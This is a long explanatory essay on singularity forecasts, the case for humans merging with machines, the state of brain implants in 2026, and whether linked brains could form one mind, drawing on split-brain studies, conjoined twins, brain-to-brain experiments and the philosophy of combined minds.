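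He traces part of his error to how he read test scores. On the kind of curve these scores usually follow, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Anyone who sees a gain of two points and expects the next gain to be the same size will forecast far too low a score.

The largest miss may be in research mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd accepts that formal confirmation could take years, so it's too early to count the forecast as wrong by 28 years. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagreed widely in a 2025 round. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30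 per cent or less.

These misses are a good reason to suspect that the panel's forecast of 2050 is too late, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much. Most of the misses concern tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A panel could expect progress in mathematics years too late and still be right about when a machine will be able to do every office job.

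### Has the singularity already begun?

In 2026, several technology leaders stopped giving dates for the singularity and said it had already started. Elon Musk wrote in January that we had entered it, and Altman said much the same in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, also described it as under way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful and spoke of its "foothills", implying that the steep part was still ahead.

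If they mean accelerating change, METR's findings at Anthropic support them, but the claim is not very informative. Kurzweil traces acceleration back to the first living cells, so by that definition the world was already in the singularity in 1950, and nothing in particular began in 2026.

Vinge's event horizon is a harder test because it requires minds greater than ours, which few researchers think exist. In a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed but only 5.9 per cent said so of superintelligence, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Forecasters have often been surprised, but they made the ordinary mistake of underestimating a trend. Altman used Vinge's image in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."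 He then predicted what AI and robots would be able to do in 2026 and 2027, although nobody past such a horizon should be able to make those predictions.

The intelligence explosion comes closest to describing something new. In the same Cybernews poll, 26.2 per cent of the researchers said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already existed. The sample is small, and the published evidence doesn't support them, since people still direct research at the leading companies. In his 2025 essay, Altman called the existing process only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Hassabis's "foothills" remark is the easiest of these to defend, but it is a forecast, and it will be right only if the self-improvement loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

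## Why and how humans are expected to merge with machines

The expectation that people will merge with machines comes from writers other than Good. They use "merger" for anything from an implant or an uploaded mind to heavy dependence on a phone, and few of them expect separate people to become one mind. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a merger, and neither does a forecast of when the explosion might happen.

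### What Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Torres expect

In his 1993 essay, Vinge included people in two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence: networks of computers and their users that might "wake up", and close interfaces between people and computers. He thought these routes would be easier than pure AI because they build on the human brain, so researchers wouldn't first have to understand what people are and then build a machine that reproduces all of it. He saw ordinary tools as a beginning, and guessed that a researcher with a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

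In his last pages, Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and he asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". This could be seen as a happy dream in which people truly know one another, or as something like his own worst case, in which minds of human quality serve as components of larger ones. Vinge did not choose between these views. He thought our ideas of good and evil might not apply, because they assume isolated minds that hardly change.

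Kurzweil has no such doubts. He predicts a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, which would come from tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries, according to Mediafax. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reported that the company displayed a headset that did not work at its event, where Kurzweil said, "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain." He describes expanding one person's mind with artificial parts, which does not require connecting it to anyone else's.

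In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he feared, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and social media feeds determining how they feel. It could end with electrodes in everyone's brain, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", which would still have separate members.

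The clearest prediction of a collective mind comes from a critic, Torres (2026), who warns in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that uploaded minds could share memories and personality traits so easily that "everyone would meld into a giant amorphous digital hive mind". "Everyone" here means everyone uploaded, and Torres expects very few people to be uploaded because the rich would keep the rest out. Torres also doubts Altman's assurance in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people rather than entities to replace them, noting that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded.

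Others define merging so broadly that it has already happened. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, reports N. Katherine Hayles's view that people and computers now think and decide together in "cognitive assemblages". If the computers failed, advanced societies could not transport food or fly aeroplanes. Kevin Kelly also thinks that humans and machines are gradually fusing and that the process is well under way. They are right that people depend on computers, but people who depend on the same computers remain separate people, as do those who share a water supply. This kind of merging is not evidence that the other kinds will follow.

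### The argument that people must merge or be left behind

Altman's case for merging rests on four premises:

1. People will build machines far more intelligent than unaided humans.
2. Unaided humans would then lose their place to the machines, through conflict or by falling behind.
3. People who merged with machines would keep up.
4. There is no better way to avoid being superseded.

If all four are true, people who want a say in the future should merge with machines. Altman reasons this way, and *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also treats merging as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their collective grasp on the world.

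The first premise is the subject of the forecasts and is assumed to be true here. Altman supports the second by comparing humans and machines to two species that both want to be dominant when only one can be. But whether a machine seeks dominance depends on the goals it acquires, and people have some influence over those.

The second premise also has a version without hostile machines. Vinge thought that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If traders with implants earned more, other traders would feel pressure to get implants even if they didn't want them. This argument gives more reason than Altman's to expect merging, but less reason to welcome it. It applies only if traders with implants also do better than machines trading alone.

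As for the fourth premise, people could decide not to build such machines, or try to build ones that look after them. Merging is not obviously safer than either option. Vinge had hoped it would be, but gave up that hope while writing about it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

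Timing is also a problem. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. His objection matters little if good interfaces exist before superintelligence, because people can then use them without the machines' help. But the AI Futures forecasters think that something close to superintelligence could arrive in 2027, and brain implants in late 2026 were still experimental devices for people with severe disabilities. If superintelligent machines have to invent the interfaces, people will depend on the goodwill of the machines that merging was supposed to protect them from.

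The third premise seems the weakest, because the human part might slow the machine down. Suppose the machine part of a merged mind takes a thousandth of a second to make each decision and the human part takes half a second to approve it. If the human part approves every decision, the merged mind makes about two decisions a second, while a rival machine makes a thousand. If the human part approves only one decision in 10,000, the merged mind is only about 5 per cent slower than the rival, but the machine part makes nearly all the decisions without human approval.

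People can choose a machine's goals by typing them, so they don't need to merge with it to set the goals and leave the rest to the machine, though that role might be very valuable. Kurzweil gives a better reason to merge, which is that people's own thoughts would run on the added hardware and so would not be slow. But if the hardware makes a mind a million times more powerful, the original brain supplies about a millionth of its power. The person has kept up only if the rest of that mind is also the person, which is a question about personal identity rather than speed.

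### What teams of people and machines achieve

Teams of people and AI systems provide some evidence on whether a human part adds anything, and chess is the oldest case. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit teams of a person and a computer, to find out whether they could do better together than either could alone. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a match of this kind in 1998. In an online tournament in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, largely because the amateurs were better at comparing their programs' suggestions. Evidently a person could add a good deal then, even without being an outstanding player. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human, which leaves a human partner fewer mistakes to catch.

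Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as a difference between averages divided by the typical spread of scores:

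| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.64 standard deviations means that the average team of a person and a machine did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. On average, though, the stronger of the two, whether person or machine, did better alone than the team did.

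In one experiment, for example, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

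Arithmetic suggests that this judgement has to improve as the machine does. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a person reverses ten of its answers. If the person picks them at random, on average nine right answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes right, so the score falls to 82. To avoid lowering the score, at least five of the ten must be mistakes. If the AI gets 99 right, a person who reverses ten answers lowers the score to 91 even if they find the one mistake.

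A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at virtually all tasks, so the last row of the table is the relevant one. The experiments are still an imperfect guide to a merged mind. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people had the final say, which is when a weaker partner can do the most damage. Only three experiments assigned each side its own parts of the work in advance. Their average result was positive, but it could easily have been chance. Teams also did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing between fixed options. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither side could do alone, where a partnership might be most useful.

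Some of these experiments told people how confident the AI was or explained its answers, and on average neither made a significant difference. This weakens another possible defense of merging, that the participants knew too little about the machine's reasoning and a direct link to the brain would fix this.

More recent evidence from AI research is more favorable to humans, since human researchers outlasted the AI agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment. That advantage may be temporary, though, because Anthropic's models have been getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. People may therefore have something to add for a while, but less as machines approach superintelligence, when human contributions matter most to the argument for merging.

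### Tools, implants and uploading

The mildest form of intelligence amplification needs no new technology. Vinge's list of projects included artists working with graphics programs, portable computers, and office networks that would help a team achieve more than its members could separately. He wanted designers to treat such a team as a "combination organism", and he put quotation marks around "group mind" when he used the term for Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. Much of this now exists, and it makes people more capable without merging their minds.

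An implant that extended thought itself would have to do much more than one used as a tool. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) states that a general-purpose interface must cover a large part of the brain and record it in fine detail. The company estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are spread over the whole brain. Aleph has an interest in stressing the limits of electrodes, because it sells a rival method that uses ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow in the brain. This method is also limited, because blood flow changes over seconds while neurons fire in thousandths of a second.

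The implant would also need to send information into the brain, and the brain would have to use it. Vinge estimated that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but noted that engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous number of electrodes precisely. He thought adding a new fast channel to the ones a brain already has would be far harder. He wrote that just putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the device. If he was right, people who are already adults may never be able to merge in the way Kurzweil describes.

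Uploading means reproducing a person's mind as a computer program. Someone would have to preserve the brain, scan it in enough detail to trace its connections, work out from the scan how each connection behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer. Tracing the thinnest nerve fibres requires a resolution of about ten nanometres. At one byte per ten-nanometre cube, a scan of a whole human brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with about 140,000 in the adult fruit fly brain for which researchers published a wiring map in 2024.

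Working out how the connections behave may be harder than scanning the brain. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small roundworm's 302 neurons. For decades they could not derive the worm's behaviour from it, because the diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that proposes to preserve people's brains for uploading. Preservation is only the first of the four steps. It kills the patient, so anyone who chooses it has to believe that a later copy would be the same person.

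### Brain implants in 2026

By October 2026, only about a hundred people had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The best-known devices come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. Neuralink announced in January that it had 21 participants. Seven of its patients were operated on in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the company said it had more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission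 for a trial is not approval of the implant.

Neuralink's implant records signals from the areas of the brain that control the hands and arms, and a computer turns them into commands. People who can't move can benefit greatly. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports that one participant fed himself with a robotic arm and that others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Several participants matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week.

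University groups had achieved faster results by decoding speech. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, each turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text, at 62 and 78 words a minute respectively, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. A healthy person would therefore be no faster with any of these devices than with a mouse and their own voice.

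Companies hope for much faster communication. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but this is a benchmark of the device, not a speed at which a patient has communicated. In 2024 Musk said that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send a one-megabyte photograph |
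|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's published figure, January 2026 | about 10 | 9 days |
| Vinge's estimate of a rate useful to stroke patients | 100 | 22 hours |
| Paradromics' benchmark | 200 | 11 hours |
| Musk's forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 | 8 seconds |

To go from 10 bits per second to a million in five years, the rate would have to double about every three and a half months.

Merge Labs, which Altman backs, has money but little to show so far. OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) put at $252 million. The lab's stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that brain interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". By October, Merge Labs had not said publicly which uses it had in mind. Two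 of its founders had earlier worked at a non-profit that used ultrasound to detect signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. The founder of a competing company told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head, and avoiding surgery would matter a great deal if healthy people are ever to use such devices.

In late 2026 Neuralink connected one participant's implant to Grok, an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the company published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. The implant only passes a person's intentions to a computer. The participant gave Grok instructions and Grok acted on them, much as it would for someone using a keyboard. Such connections still encourage people to speak of a merger. In *The Merge*, a profile of the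 first Neuralink patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance describes AI as "fused right into his brain".

### From one person to many

Even a perfect link between one person and one machine would leave that person separate from everyone else. Musk said on the podcast that faster implants might open new ways of interacting with other humans, but only if they had implants too. Giving implants to that many people could take a long time. The head of a rival company said in The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* that "high-volume" production realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and perhaps eventually to tens of thousands. At 10,000 a year, it would take a century to reach a million people.

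The devices would then have to put one person's thoughts into another person's brain. Neuralink's implant reads brain signals and passes them to a computer. Cochlear implants send signals to the auditory nerve, but the listener hears sounds and still has to interpret them. A few experiments have passed very simple messages from one brain to another.

A link would also need a way to translate between brains, because no two are wired alike. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink trained a decoder, the software that interprets brain signals, on one participant and moved it to another with 99 per cent of its settings unchanged. The decoder did better than the second participant's existing one. Academic researchers had already trained a decoder on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and it helped with eight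 different decoding tasks, according to *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025). Different brains evidently have a good deal in common in how they control movement. But engineers can check a decoder for movement by watching where the cursor goes, and nobody could check in the same way whether a device had passed on a memory of someone's grandmother accurately.

Torres's hive mind of uploads would not need surgery or electrodes, and programs can exchange data very quickly, but memories would still have to be translated between uploads. A brain seems to store a memory as small changes to many connections, and those changes make sense only in combination with the rest of that brain's wiring, so they could not simply be copied into a differently wired upload. Perhaps an advanced machine could solve that problem. The uploads could then share memories, but they could also refuse or keep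 some private, so Torres needs a further reason to conclude that they would all meld into one.

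## Whether many minds can become one mind

Two linked brains, or two uploads that trade memories, might solve problems far better together than apart but still be two subjects, each with its own experiences. Research on collective intelligence measures what groups can do, so it provides little evidence about whether they could have a group mind.

### What makes a group intelligent

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per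 cent of the variation in the groups' scores. Groups that scored high on this factor also played draughts better against a computer.

The factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or with the intelligence of its smartest member. It was higher in groups that included more women, shared the talking more equally, or had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

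Other psychologists disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017, from three studies, that members' individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking or from having more women. In the same year Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and several co-workers replied in 2021 with data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found the factor again, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did.

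The pooled data make it likely that some groups perform better than others across many tasks, though supporters of the idea did the analysis and the reason for the difference is still unsettled.

### An explosion without a single mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend this social view of intelligence to the singularity. They argue that the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". Earlier leaps in intelligence, they say, came from new ways of combining minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing allowed institutions to coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than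 he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with trillions of AI agents, and to grow "like a city".

Evans and Agüera y Arcas draw their AI evidence from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier study, they and others found that this writing often takes the form of a debate between different perspectives that question and correct one another. Strengthening the debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. Models rewarded only for right answers also developed more of this behaviour.

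This is a good reason to think that argument improves reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model, so it doesn't rule out a single system pulling ahead of the rest. A company could run a million copies of its best model, organise them into departments with rival views, and keep the whole society to itself. The historical pattern isn't decisive either, because no earlier society could copy its best thinker.

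The essay forecasts something close to the opposite of a hive mind for people. Evans and colleagues expect each person to move in and out of many teams a day, directing several AI agents in one team and sharing an agent with other people in the next. They compare the largest of these teams to a corporation or a state, which can act as a unit without having experiences. If they are right, an intelligence explosion could be thoroughly collective while each person kept a separate mind.

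### Bandwidth as the edge of a self

Good wrote in 1962 that whether closely linked machines were one or several would be a matter of definition. He was thinking of how they would work. Machines that could communicate well enough to act as one would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have only "the slow medium of speech". Vinge applied a similar idea to the self, suggesting that a future ethics might have rules for "distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". He also expected a self-aware mind to grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

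Good's remark is right about machines as tools. An AI agent can already copy itself, give the copies parts of a task and combine their results, and it makes little difference whether an engineer counts one agent or twelve. Experience seems different, because a definition can't settle whether the person beside you feels your toothache too.

Bandwidth alone cannot determine where one self ends and another begins either. A good video call carries about two million bits per second in each direction, yet the callers do not become one mind. Each sees the picture through their eyes, has to interpret it, and can doubt it. A more plausible version of the idea counts only information that passes directly between the parts of a brain that perceive and think, in a form that both sides can use immediately. The two halves of a human brain have a link of this kind, which surgeons have sometimes cut.

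### Cutting one brain in two

The corpus callosum is the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. The neuroscientist Michael Miller says it has about 250 million fibres (quoted in Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*), while Fabri and Polonara (2023) give a range of 200 to 800 million. Cutting it can reduce severe epileptic seizures that nothing else controls.

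Afterwards, patients behave normally in most situations, but not in some careful tests. If the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right, only the left hemisphere receives "dog". That hemisphere also controls speech in most people, so the patient reports seeing "dog". But when asked to draw the word with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, the patient draws a fire, so neither hemisphere has combined the words into "hot dog".

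Many researchers concluded that the operation leaves a patient with two minds. Edward de Haan disputes this in an abstract for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium held in March 2026. He and his colleagues studied two patients who could not compare things shown on opposite sides but could report what was on either side, with either hand or in words, well above chance. De Haan infers that the cut divides perception without necessarily creating two conscious agents.

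Miller and his colleagues got a different result with new patients in Germany. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three people after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. When the experimenter touched one woman's finger, she could point to the spot with the same hand in 26 of 26 trials. When asked to show the matching spot on her other hand, she succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing. She also said she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although that hand had located every touch. Some of the German patients did a version of de Haan's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and they showed no sign of unified control.

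Bekir and colleagues suspect that de Haan's patients used cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from movements the other makes. That may explain the disagreement, but with so few patients on each side, differences between people could also explain it. One of the three German patients could follow spoken commands and copy patterns with either hand. Information still travels between the hemispheres by other routes after a complete cut. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which pools fifty years of data, covers a test in which people press a button when they see a flash. Patients took about 36 to 61 milliseconds longer when the flash was on the side opposite the hand, a greater delay than in healthy people.

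The most useful patient for the bandwidth idea is a man known as BT. His surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum uncut. Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt. He showed no disconnection on any test, however, and located touches perfectly both within and across his hands. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain scans consistent with these results.

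Bekir and colleagues propose that a small link is enough to restore normal function if it exceeds a threshold. If unity instead declined steadily with the number of fibres, BT should have been mostly divided. Another patient with a similar and possibly smaller remnant did have some disconnection, which fits the proposal. But he was probably tested within a year of his operation and BT after six years, so the time since surgery, rather than the size of the remnant, could explain the difference. Nobody had tested BT earlier, so he may have regained his unity gradually or never lost it.

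BT is also an imperfect model for joining two people. His hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation and shared every memory of his life. Two strangers' brains would have no such history, so the number of fibres that was enough for him might do much less for them.

These tests measure whether information on one side is available for speech and action on the other, so they don't directly count subjects. A very good link might let two subjects pass all of them, and a poor memory for what the left hand had touched might make a single subject fail some.

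### Twins who share sensations

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, come closest to a natural link between two people's brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses, to the other's. In a 2011 profile in *The New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus described how one twin seemed to feel what the other was drinking. Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana did not, and when only Krista was eating it, Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue.

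If the report is accurate, the twins shared a taste but disagreed about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a direct link between brains creates a single subject. Dominus also noticed that each girl often said "I", but she never heard either say "we".

It is less clear whether the twins share one experience or have two very similar ones. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in *A case of shared consciousness* (2021), argues that they probably do share some experiences while remaining distinct subjects, but he accepts that no practical experiment could show this directly. Most of the evidence comes from the family and from journalists, and nobody has published thorough tests of what passes between the twins. Their brains grew around the connection from before birth, the arrangement Vinge thought most likely to work, yet by every account they are two girls with different tastes.

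A thought experiment in *Mindmelding* involves stretching every fibre between one person's temporal lobes and the rest of the brain, then running a branch of each to the matching place in a second person's prefrontal lobes. The second person might then experience the first one's conscious states, but they would still be two people, one with access to the other's experience.

### Brains linked by machines

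Artificial links between brains are far cruder. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) described the first human experiment. As two people played a computer game together, one imagined moving a hand, and a magnetic pulse over the other's motor cortex passed on the command. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) then connected three people at a time. A review from January 2026, *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still presents BrainNet as the start of a new stage in linking several brains.

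BrainNet's participants sat in separate rooms and played a simple version of the video game *Tetris*. Two Senders could see whether a falling block needed turning to fill a gap, and the Receiver, who controlled the block, could not see the gap. The exchange worked as follows:

1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed at different rates for "yes" and "no". Electrodes on the scalp detected which rate appeared in the person's brain activity.
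2. A magnetic coil sent a pulse into the Receiver's visual cortex for each Sender in turn. A strong pulse produced a flash of light, meaning "yes", and a weak one produced nothing.
3. The Receiver chose whether to turn the block, also by looking at one of two lights.
4. The Senders saw the result, and everyone repeated the process once in case the Receiver had made a mistake.

Five groups each played 16 rounds of the game and got 81 per cent right on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did so even though the computer deliberately altered one Sender's advice to make it wrong in 10 of the 16 rounds. Over the session, the Receivers learned which Sender to trust. Jiang and colleagues see this as a step towards a "social network" of brains, and the comparison is apt because the participants still acted as separate people. The Receiver saw a flash, read a prompt identifying the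 Sender, and decided whether to believe the answer.

The link was also very slow. Each exchange delivered at most two bits, one from each Sender, and took 28 seconds if everyone used the full ten seconds allowed for a decision, including the eight-second safety gap between pulses. The table compares this with other links. Its figure for the corpus callosum is based on one bit per second per fibre, which is probably too low.

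| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| BrainNet, at best | 0.07 |
| Neuralink's published figure for controlling a cursor | 10 |
| Musk's forecast for implants by about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| A video call | 2,000,000 |
| A tenth of the corpus callosum | 25,000,000 |
| The whole corpus callosum | 250,000,000 |

On these figures, the link between the halves of one brain is more than three billion times as fast as BrainNet. Even the speed Musk forecasts is only 1/250 of that link's. No experiment has therefore come near the conditions under which minds might be expected to merge, so the fact that BrainNet didn't merge them is no evidence that it can't happen.

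Animal experiments have used implanted electrodes, which can both record and stimulate brain activity. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (2015), Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues connected the brains of three or four rats and reported that the network did as well as single rats or better. In one task, a computer stimulated the first rat with one of two electrical patterns and worked out from its brain activity which pattern it had received. The computer then passed that pattern to the second rat, then the third, and finally back to the first. The pattern was still correct after all four steps 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance and 16 per cent when a single rat did every step. This works out to a success rate of about 77 per cent per step.

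The rats did less joint thinking than the title suggests. In the best-known task, in which they "forecast" rain from temperature and air pressure, the computer assigned a pattern to each kind of weather, applied the rule that rising temperature and falling pressure mean rain, and sent the rats the result to identify. In another task, four rats earned water when their brain activity rose and fell together. Pais-Vieira and colleagues state that no neural information passed between the rats, which were responding to the same pulse at the same moment.

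Two monkeys came closer to a shared action in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), where they moved one virtual arm with their brain activity. In some sessions, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal movement and the other its vertical movement. Their brain activity became more alike over long training, but this presumably also happens when two people carry a sofa together, and the monkeys' signals were combined only in the computer that drew the arm.

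### Whether a group could have experiences

Experiments can't yet show what it would take for several brains to form one subject, so the answer depends largely on theory. *When Two Become One*, which discusses brain-to-brain links and conjoined twins, suggests that a merger of minds may be less fanciful than it sounds, because an ordinary mind could already be a merger of specialised "mini-minds" for language, memory and so on.

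In his 2015 paper *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some group minds may already exist. Materialists believe that minds are wholly physical, so a brain must be conscious because of how its matter is organised and what it does. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread over detachable limbs that signal to one another with light, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. He argues that if these aliens talked and planned as we do, it would be prejudice to deny that they were conscious. The United States is also a physical system whose parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, pursues goals and defends itself when attacked. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist has no good reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the United States.

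One reason might be that an insect in the alien's head understands nothing the alien says, whereas everything intelligent the United States does comes from some intelligent person. We can explain a country's threat by pointing to the people who wrote it, so such behaviour is little evidence of any further mind. This weakens the argument without refuting it, because a group mind could exist even if we did not need it to explain anything. But if Schwitzgebel is right, more than 300 million people already belong to a group mind without noticing, and a group mind of that sort would not take away anyone's separate experience.

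Others hold that experiences cannot be pooled at all. William James gave the classic argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined telling each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stood together and however hard each thought of his word, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence. If a thirteenth person heard all the words, that person's experience would be a new one alongside the other twelve, not a sum of them. James had given up this view by 1909.

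Sam Coleman gave a sharper version of the objection in 2014. He imagined one subject who sees only red and another who sees only blue. A combined subject would see both colours. But seeing only red was part of the first subject's point of view, and nothing in the combined mind sees only red, so that point of view has not survived. On this argument, one mind could replace two but could never contain them as parts.

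Luke Roelofs defends combination in *Combining Minds* (2019). Roelofs thinks a whole can have an experience because one of its parts has it, just as a house is on fire if its kitchen is, though there is only one fire. The part remains a subject. Whether the result is a unified mind or a mere collection depends on how the experiences are connected, for instance whether each one can affect the others. Roelofs can therefore answer Coleman that the combined subject has the first subject's experience of red without the "only", because "only" described what the first subject lacked and was not part of what it saw. The answer seems sound, but it also makes composite subjects very common, since even two people in a lift would form one that has all their experiences. By a group mind, most people mean a unified one, and for that Roelofs still needs the connections that BT has and BrainNet lacks.

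Integrated information theory rules out overlapping minds. It uses Φ (phi) to measure how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. If two people's brains each have a Φ of 10 and the linked pair has a Φ of 9, there are two minds. If one more wire raises the pair's Φ to 10.1, a single mind suddenly replaces both. If this theory is right, Good was wrong about conscious systems, because the number of minds is a fact determined by the wiring.

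Christof Koch, who supports the theory, described the reverse process at the symposium. He said that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres should at some point turn one mind into two. He considers BT's case support for this, since a thin ribbon of fibres seems to have kept his mind whole. The case is weaker evidence than Koch suggests, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so the theory did not predict how many fibres BT would need. Any theory in which a damaged network can reroute its signals would also predict a threshold. The theory is also contested, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

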